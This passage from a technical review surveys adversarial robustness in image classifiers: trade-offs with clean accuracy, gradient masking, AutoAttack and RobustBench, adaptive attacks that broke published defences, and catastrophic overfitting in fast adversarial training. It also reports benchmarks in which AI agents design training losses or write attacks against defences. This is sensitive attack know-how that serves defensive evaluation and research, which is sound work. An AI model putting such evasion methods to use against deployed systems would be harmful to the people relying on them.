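No way of combining the features avoids the trade-off. Under this attack, a typical cat has a strong feature near +1 and weak features that look like a dog's, and so does an unaltered dog whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The attacker can make the match exact by leaving the strong feature alone. To beat 95% on clean data, a classifier has to get some of these unusual dogs right, but then it also misclassifies the attacked cats that look the same. The attacked cats are 19 times as common, because the strong feature is right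 95% of the time and wrong 5%, so robust accuracy can't exceed 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 97% clean accuracy can have at most 57% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%.

Zhang and colleagues gave a more extreme example of the trade-off, in which each input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the true label alternates between intervals of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but every point lies within ε of an interval with the other label, so an attack can always change its answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, and no attack can affect it.

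### The case that it comes from training or data

Real photographs may not be like either example. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured distances between images in standard datasets and found that images of different classes lie more than 2ε apart. Their ε-balls don't overlap, so a classifier could give every ball a single, correct label. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods that fail to find such a classifier, or find one that does poorly on new images.

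This rules out the alternating strips, but it is weaker evidence against the cats and dogs example. Two inputs drawn from that example will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of their 10,000 noisy features, far more than 2ε = 0.12. A sample of them would therefore pass the same distance test, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs. A better reason to doubt that accuracy and robustness must conflict is that people can usually still name the object in a photograph after its pixels are changed by up to 8/255.

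Even when a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists, training on limited data can fail to find it. Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in noiseless linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). Many rules fit a small training set equally well. Adding altered inputs with their correct answers changes which of these rules training produces, and the new rule can have higher error on ordinary inputs. With enough data, only one rule fits and the problem disappears.

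In their remedy, robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and the robust network trains on these as well as on the original ones. In the version with TRADES, the robust network is trained to match the ordinary network's predictions on each unlabelled image, both before and after the attack. This brings its predictions on clean images closer to those of the more accurate network, while still penalising any change under attack.

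### What better networks show

If the conflict were built into photographs at 8/255, robust networks should have stayed well below ordinary ones in clean accuracy. On RobustBench they have nearly caught up:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Larger network, no added images, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 100 million synthetic images, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
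| 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |

Between 2019 and 2024, clean accuracy rose by almost nine points and robust accuracy by more than 20. The two networks from 2019 with more than 91% clean accuracy had robust accuracies of only 34.22% and 29.35%. So most of robust networks' loss of clean accuracy in 2019 was avoidable. Synthetic images contributed substantially to the improvement, which fits the limited-data explanation well.

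Robustness and clean accuracy may still conflict to some extent. The ordinary network in the table is smaller than the leading robust ones and was trained without synthetic images, so a fair comparison would probably show a gap wider than 1.1 points. The best robust network still fails on a quarter of the images under attack, and nobody has shown that eliminating those failures would leave clean accuracy intact.

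Another way to recover clean accuracy is to combine two trained networks. *MixedNUTS* (2024) mixes the output probabilities of an ordinary classifier and a robust one, without training either further. It relies on robust networks being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. A simple transformation exaggerates this difference, so the robust network tends to determine the prediction when it is right and the ordinary one when it is not. The mixture reached 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, the latter under an attack adapted to the method. A robust network of the same design as its robust half, also trained with 50 million synthetic images, reaches 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on its own. Compared with that network, the mixture gained about two points of clean accuracy and lost about one point of robust accuracy, but it requires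 running a second large network on every image. An earlier method, which had to train an extra network to do the mixing, reached 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy.

### New losses in 2025 and 2026

Guarantees of the kind Zhang and colleagues proved cover all possible classifiers, but training searches only those that one network design can represent. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) studies guarantees for such restricted sets. The standard approach for two classes is to minimise the worst value in the ball of an ordinary convex loss, such as the logistic loss. Zhong proved that this approach has no useful guarantee for most sets of classifiers used in practice, because the loss can be close to its minimum when the robust error is not. Zhong also proposed smoother adversarial losses that do have guarantees, and reports that they beat a well-tuned version of TRADES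 in both clean and robust accuracy in every setting tested.

Wang and colleagues studied which training images need a full-strength attack. They identified boundary images, which the network classifies correctly but can misclassify under an attack of just 0.8/255. Some earlier methods gave these images more weight, while others weakened the attack on them. When Wang and colleagues cut the attack on boundary images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or to nothing, robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable choice of weaker attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images badly damaged robustness. In these experiments the network also trained on misclassified images without any attack, whereas MART emphasizes those images.

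Their method therefore uses a fixed, weaker attack on boundary images. It also adds a term to the loss that works on two randomly cropped or otherwise modified copies of each image:

1. Attack both copies.
2. Blend the two attacked copies into one image.
3. Penalise the network if its prediction on the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked copies.

The method aims to make the network's output change gradually as the image changes, rather than stay fixed and then jump. On the small network from the earlier comparison, it scored 83.69% on clean images and 47.94% under AutoAttack, which is 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than plain PGD training. But Cons-AT, an older method that makes predictions on two attacked copies of an image agree, had already reached 83.42% and 47.72%. The differences between these two methods are within the variation between runs.

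The gains over stronger baselines are also modest:

| Method, on a similar small network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| Robust Alignment added to ReBAT (2026) | 82.76% | 51.65% |

The 2026 method improves on its closest rival by 0.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Compared with averaging the weights during PGD training, it gains 1.8 points of robust accuracy but loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy, so a trade-off remains. Its lead in the combined ranking also depends on weighting clean and robust accuracy equally, which not every user would accept. Between 2019 and 2024, larger networks and synthetic images raised both measures by far more than any of these losses has.

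### AI agents as designers of training losses

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same problem to AI agents. Each of the benchmark's 140 tasks asks an agent to invent a better machine-learning method, and one task is on ℓ∞ adversarial training. The agent may rewrite the loss and the training attack, but not the network, the data, the learning rate or the final test, which covers MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It can see working code for PGD training, TRADES, MART and TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the images. It gets three trial runs and no web search.

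Qwen 3.6 Plus, one of five models tested, produced this loss:

clean cross-entropy + w × attacked cross-entropy + 6w × KL divergence

where w is 1 minus the probability of the correct label on the attacked image. The loss is close to a blend of the examples the agent had seen, with the divergence and the factor of 6 from TRADES and a weight like MART's, computed on the attacked image instead of the clean one. It did best of the five agents on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and worst on MNIST. The experts who reviewed the code suggested that the weighting helps on harder problems but destabilises training on easy ones.

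They found GPT-5.4's method the most distinctive. Its attack maximises cross-entropy plus a term for the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels. Its training loss gives more weight to images where that gap is small or the prediction on the clean image has low confidence. No other agent's method accounted for the gap explicitly, although a prediction is wrong exactly when a wrong label outscores the correct one.

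On each of the benchmark's measures, the worst human-designed baseline gets 0 and the best gets 50. Across the eight tasks on trustworthy learning, including this one, GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4, the other four agents averaged between 26.2 and 33.5, and the best human-designed methods averaged 45.6. These tests date from the spring of 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

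## How robust accuracy is measured, and how the measurement misleads

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as on the network. For example, MART's lead over plain PGD training disappeared when AutoAttack replaced PGD-10 in the evaluation. Many published defences scored highly because they were tested against weak attacks.

### Gradient masking

PGD needs a gradient that points towards higher loss. In gradient masking, the gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced this to operations without a usable derivative, randomness and very long computations. A loss that is too flat has the same effect, even in an otherwise ordinary network.

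The flat case comes from the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, its input gradient is

∇ₓL = (1 − p) × (∇ₓz_wrong − ∇ₓz_correct)

where z_wrong and z_correct are the two scores and p is the probability of the correct label. Suppose the correct score leads by 2, so that p is 88% and the factor 1 − p is 0.12. Now multiply both scores by 100 on every image. The network's answers stay the same, so it is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the lead is now 200 and 1 − p is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would do no harm, but a gradient of exactly zero leaves the image where it is.

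In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Nearly all the entries of the network's input gradient were zero, and PGD had little effect until Croce and Hein divided its scores by a constant.

Other defences disrupt the gradient by design. k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss changes in jumps that the gradient doesn't capture. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues plotted the loss near a clean image and saw such jumps within a change of 0.1%. They also found an accidental case, in which a defence took the exponential of its scores and then the logarithm. The two operations cancel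 out mathematically but make the gradient numerically unstable, and removing them broke the defence. When an attacker can't remove such an operation, a standard remedy is to keep it when computing the network's output but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

A defence that randomly alters the image or the network produces a different gradient on every run, but an attacker can usually recover a useful direction by averaging over many runs. Randomness also makes it less clear what counts as robust. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed just by submitting it repeatedly.

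A defence that passes the image through a network many times before classifying it behaves like an extremely deep network, so the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control on its way back to the image.

Training can also unintentionally mask gradients, as happens at the end of catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can occur in single-step adversarial training. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that even TRADES masks gradients under some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate.

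### Two rounds of failed defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018. Each paper claimed that its defence resisted an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Four of the seven had been reported as robust on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, and the attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 9%.

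The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the other kept 15%, at about half the usual ε.

Each defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. Almost no papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Most added no robustness. The attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original researchers had reused an attack that had worked on an older defence, without adapting it to their own. The designers of twelve of the defences accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

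For k-WTA combined with adversarial training, the original paper reported 50.0% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over many points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone leaves a network of that size with well over 40%, so adding k-WTA had destroyed the protection that adversarial training provides. This is probably because the attack used in training also followed useless gradients, which gave the network little to learn from.

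Another of the thirteen defenses tried to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. It added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores shifted too much. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the detector could catch PGD images because they produced unusually confident mistakes. It could also catch images from attacks that make the smallest possible change, because those images lie so close to the decision boundary that noise changes the answer. They therefore produced images with scores like those of an ordinary image from another class. These images fooled the classifier every time, and after one refinement to the attack, the detector caught none of them.

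### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an evaluation has gone wrong:

- A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack, although the multi-step attack should be stronger.
- An attack that can't see the gradients beats one that can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images, although it could replace the picture entirely.
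- Random sampling inside the ball finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

Any of these signs is good evidence that the attack is underperforming, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it is working, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledged. Researchers still began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the five signs do not cover every kind of gradient masking, so a defence can pass the test and still mask its gradients. They were mainly concerned with defences that add random noise inside the network.

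### The four parts of AutoAttack

PGD's success depends on the step size, the number of steps and the loss. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could choose these badly, so they built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with all settings fixed in advance.

1. **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, going back each time to the best image found so far. It corrects for badly chosen steps but still uses cross-entropy, so saturated scores can defeat it.
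2. **APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss inside the ball. It sometimes works where masking defeats APGD-CE.
4. **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the network's scores and never uses a gradient, so it can expose masking that blocks the others.

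The basic form of the second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

−(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the correct label, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong label has the highest score.

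An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein's results for five networks show why a single attack is not enough. Each figure is the accuracy that remains after the attack, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
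| Network with saturated scores | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| k-WTA | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other, which is reassuring. On the network with saturated scores, APGD-CE almost completely fails. On k-WTA, FAB fails on every image, while random search does best. Random search is also the strongest attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network, possibly because the brightness thresholds in that network's first layer flatten the loss around many pixels.

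APGD-DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks across all the deterministic networks tested. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, whereas the largest gap was 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB. Combining the attacks also helps when their scores are similar, because they often succeed on different images.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic ones, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. The accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. In the one exception, accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, but the defence's designers had used an attack with 180 restarts, which required much more computation than AutoAttack.

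They also tested nine classifiers with random components, averaging gradients over 20 runs. All nine had lower robust accuracy than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

Most of the plainer forms of adversarial training lost between two and five points, so their original figures were only slightly too high. The large drops were mainly in defences that had been reported as much more robust. Several with record reported robustness turned out to be less robust than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues.

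### RobustBench and its rules

Croce and colleagues set up the RobustBench leaderboard so that readers would not have to rely on each paper's own tests. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on the submitted weights. To make a standard test meaningful, they admit only classifiers that

- have input gradients that are not zero in general,
- always give the same answer to the same image, and
- do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying.

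Each rule excludes a common source of masking. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules usually make attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test evaluates all of them reliably. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if a reliable test appears.

AutoAttack may be too weak for some networks that the rules admit. The leaderboard therefore ranks entries by a second column, the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other valid evaluation. AutoAttack also issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. This automates the check for the second of the five warning signs.

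### What adaptive attacks did to leaderboard entries

k-WTA prompted that warning. Its designers had reported 52.4%, and AutoAttack found 18.50%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one brought the figure down to 7.40%. AutoAttack had exposed most of the exaggeration but still gave more than twice the accuracy that a simple follow-up did.

Three other entries add something to a network that was already robust, so the original network provides a comparison. The figures come from RobustBench:

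| Defence added | Original network | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

A neural ODE computes its output by solving a differential equation. The stable version is designed to make small disturbances die out as the solution settles. It seemed to raise robust accuracy by almost five points, but many adversarial images made for the original network also fooled the new one, and they brought its robust accuracy below the original network's.

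MeanSparse modifies a trained network by replacing a feature with its average value wherever the two are close. This removes small variations that an attacker might exploit, but it also makes the feature constant near its average, so the gradient there is zero. An adaptive attack that used a smooth approximation for the gradient removed the apparent gain on both networks. MeanSparse would rank first on the leaderboard if only AutoAttack were counted, but the adaptive result puts it second, 0.6 points behind the same network without MeanSparse.

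Adaptive attacks do not always lower measured robust accuracy this much. The robust accuracy of MixedNUTS, which mixes an ordinary classifier with a robust one, fell only from 70.08% to 69.71% under the attack its designers adapted to it.

### Diffusion purification

Other add-ons are meant to clean the image before it reaches the classifier. The best known uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures in many small steps. The defence adds enough noise to mask the attacker's change, runs the model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. It is attractive because it works with an existing classifier and doesn't depend on a particular attack.

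Diffusion-based purification combines randomness with a long chain of computations, so it is very hard to test, and RobustBench's rule against random classifiers excludes it. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier evaluations had computed the gradient through the chain incorrectly and had tried too few random draws. Once they corrected both, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that purified the image several times and took a majority vote. Another group independently reached the same conclusion with the DiffHammer testing system.

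The number of draws matters because an attacker may be able to try again. If purification rescues an altered image 90% of the time and the draws are independent, it will rescue that image in all ten of ten attempts only 35% of the time. Testing each image once would give the 90% figure.

### Activation amplification and attenuation

In June 2026, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues published a newer add-on, A3, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. A3 is a module near the end of the network that learns how strongly to shrink each feature. During training it also produces an amplified version of the features, and the loss encourages the network to do better with the shrunken features than with the amplified ones. After training, the module only shrinks features. Because k-WTA had failed, they avoided hard cut-offs and made every operation differentiable.

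The A3 paper tests the method with FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100, a 30-step attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, and AutoAttack. In its checks for gradient masking, accuracy fell as the number of steps or ε increased, and the gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy more than Square Attack did. The paper doesn't include an attack designed specifically for A3.

On a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD training, the benefit depends heavily on the attack:

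| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

The total gain is 9.5 points against PGD-20 but only 3.0 against AutoAttack. Switching the module on accounts for 7.1 of the 9.5 points and 0.6 of the 3.0. Most of the improvement that survives AutoAttack therefore comes from the way A3 changes training, while the shrinking mainly weakens PGD. This pattern is reason to suspect gradient masking, but it does not prove it. An adaptive attack would help settle the question, especially since MeanSparse lost gains of one to two points that AutoAttack had confirmed. PGD training with weight averaging took a similar small network to 49.89% robust accuracy without an added module.

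### Faster and stronger standard tests

AutoAttack is slow on large networks. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that testing the two leading CIFAR-10 networks with it takes about 115 and 177 hours on one V100 graphics processor. Much of the computation goes into Square Attack, which queries the network thousands of times for each image that the other attacks fail to break.

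Their alternative lets the search leave the ε-ball for a few steps before bringing the image back inside, which helps it escape poor local maxima. On 105 networks from RobustBench, it needed on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack, and it gave a lower accuracy for 95 of them. Most of the differences were small. For example, the measured accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network fell from 73.71% to 73.59%.

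The differences are small, but they aren't just luck. For one network, the new attack broke every image that AutoAttack had broken and 18 more. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 random seeds, and it failed on ten of them with every seed.

For most adversarially trained networks, a quite different attack gives almost the same accuracy as AutoAttack, which suggests that poor optimisation does not badly inflate the leaderboard figures. The figures can be less reliable for networks with unusual components. On the 2023 network with MeanSparse, the faster attack lowered accuracy only from 72.08% to 71.85%, while the adaptive attack lowered it to 68.94%. A general attack can therefore be faster and stronger than AutoAttack and still miss a weakness specific to one defence.

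Talluri's review describes an attack by Guo and colleagues for cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and steers the search in a poor direction. The attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The review also covers a screening score that measures how well a network separates the classes internally, without running any attack. Computing the score is about 30 times faster than running PGD, but its developers validated it only on convolutional networks, so it is better for choosing which networks to test than for replacing the test.

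### AI agents that test defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. But an AI agent can read about a defence and write an attack tailored to it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents do this. Each agent received a paper describing a defence and the code for that defence, and had to produce images that fooled it. Scoring is simple, because a program can check whether each image stays within the perturbation limit and whether the classifier mislabels it.

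The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. To find the research ones, the researchers started from more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 suitable defences with public code, but most of these would not run even after a few hours of work.

An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences succeeded on 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The two sets contain similar ideas, so the lower success rates on real defences seem to come largely from untidy research code. Giving the agents a published paper that explained how to break the defence did not significantly improve their results, which suggests that they had more trouble carrying out an attack than thinking of one.

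These results are from March 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. A capable agent could give every new defence a serious adaptive test before publication, which human experts don't have time to do. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

### Is the benchmark a good stand-in for real threats?

Even a perfect measurement at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 might be a poor guide to robustness in practice. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detection programs and human observers can spot them almost every time, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. It also argues that results on such small images do not carry over well to larger ones, where gradient-based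 attacks appear to be even easier to detect.

Croce and colleagues had accepted part of this before the criticism appeared. They describe resistance to small ℓ∞ changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. They defend the benchmark partly because robust networks have proved useful for applying what a network has learned to new tasks and for interpreting its decisions.

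The argument from detection also has a weakness, because a program that recognises AutoAttack's images may not recognise those of an attacker who knows about the program. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors with adaptive attacks, and the noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues tested went from catching 71.4% of attacks to catching none. Detectability is a fair criticism of AutoAttack as a model of real attackers, but it does not make a vulnerable classifier safe.

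The objection about image size is stronger. RobustBench helps by having a separate ImageNet leaderboard at 4/255, but many new methods are still published with results only on CIFAR-10 and similarly small images. For example, the largest images used to test A3 come from Tiny ImageNet and are 64 pixels wide.

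## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into repeated attack steps, so taking just one step saves time. Single-step methods, often called fast adversarial training, need only about twice as much computation per pass through the data as ordinary training.

Wong and colleagues started each FGSM step from a random point in the ball and trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 in six minutes. Seven-step PGD training with the same time-saving shortcuts took 17 minutes to reach the same accuracy. On a small MNIST network, where exact verification is feasible, they proved 96.8% of test images safe at ε = 0.1 after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so the robustness is real, at least on an easy problem.

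But single-step training can fail completely. When the same researchers started FGSM from the unaltered image, the CIFAR-10 network had 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. A random start raised PGD accuracy to 44.01%. Increasing the step size from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it further to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to zero.

They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly drops to almost nothing, even on the training images, while the network still resists the single-step attack used in training. Stopping just before the drop preserves some robustness. In the run without a random start, this gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

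### The collapse at close range

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements. Pan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Within one epoch (one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network remained robust to FGSM. The collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

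Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights much more often. With a checkpoint every 25 batches, the fall turned out to take 75 batches. Two checkpoints 100 batches apart, on either side of it, differ as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means the two attacks change the image in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. After the collapse, the FGSM step no longer leads towards higher loss, so the network is in effect training on harmless images. That would also explain why clean accuracy rises. Even a short multi-step attack fails to reveal the problem, because the gradients are now masked. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network.

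The cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the fall, which gives a brief warning. Statistics collected once per epoch are too infrequent to show this decline reliably.

The network also lost robustness on different images at different times. Of the validation images that it had classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The early failures tended to be images on which the correct class had only a small lead to begin with. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order.

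### A direction that the training loss barely registers

Besides the current weights w, Pan saved a running average of them, an exponential moving average (EMA), updated after every batch:

average ← 0.9995 × average + 0.0005 × w

The last 100 batches contribute only about 5% of this average, so it changes slowly. Its PGD-10 accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse.

Pan then evaluated the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along any of the 12 lines. On the six that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, and the training loss was no lower at the collapsed end than at the averaged end.

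Gradient descent corrects a change in the weights only if the change raises the training loss. Pan therefore argues that nothing pushes the weights back once they start to move in this direction, and that random variation between batches lets them drift until the model is no longer robust.

The path may be less flat than it appears from the 7.5% change in loss. The training protocol uses label smoothing, which here lowers the target probability for the correct class from 100% to about 64%. A network that matched these targets perfectly would still have a loss of about 1.44, and one that guessed at random would have a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of the difference between those two losses.

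### Resetting the weights to their average

Since the averaged weights stay robust, they can serve as a backup. After each epoch, Pan's method measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, which the protocol already does to select the final network. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its previous best, the method replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues training.

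If the threshold is too high, the reset can come too late. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by a single epoch. The average had already deteriorated by then, and the network ended with 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.61% at the usual threshold.

Pan combined the resets with a single-step method whose loss also penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none collapsed with them. With resets, the average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, compared with 50.10% for the best earlier fast method in the comparison and 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with weight averaging. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

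The resets make the method more reliable but do not raise its best score. The two unprotected runs that did not collapse averaged 50.67%, and three of the four protected runs never triggered a reset. Pan acknowledges that four successes are limited evidence. A method that collapsed half the time would still complete four runs without collapsing one time in 16. The check would also have missed the failure of one unprotected run, where accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test images collapsed.

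Resetting the weights to their average does not fix plain FGSM training, even though Pan measured the collapse there. It gave 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as keeping the best checkpoint from plain FGSM training. Pan attributes the failure to steady drift in the weights. Averaging cancels random back-and-forth drift, but if the weights keep moving in one direction, the average follows after a delay. With no limit on resets, the method reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was itself getting worse.

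This weakens the explanation that the weights drift aimlessly. In plain FGSM training, something seems to push them towards collapse, and the other explanations are attempts to identify it.

### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation exactly if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured how nearly this holds using gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ball.

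In their FGSM run on CIFAR-10, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. In that epoch, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to zero while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, one step had been nearly as effective as many, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

Catastrophic overfitting also occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not identify particular filters as the cause.

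### Abnormal adversarial examples

When the loss surface curves, a long step can pass over the peak and come down on the other side. Suppose the loss after a step of s/255 in the FGSM direction is

1 + 0.2s − 0.03s²

The loss peaks at about 1.33 when s is 3.3. A full step of 8/255 overshoots this peak and gives a loss of 0.68, lower than the loss of 1 on the unaltered image. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls such cases abnormal adversarial examples and argues that training on them further distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. In random-start FGSM training at 16/255, the collapse came in epoch 9, and a penalty that suppressed abnormal examples prevented it.

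Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found further signs of overshooting. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM perturbations of several sizes, and its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had adapted to steps of about the training size and was vulnerable to shorter ones. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to attacks that always have the same length.

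### The trigger account

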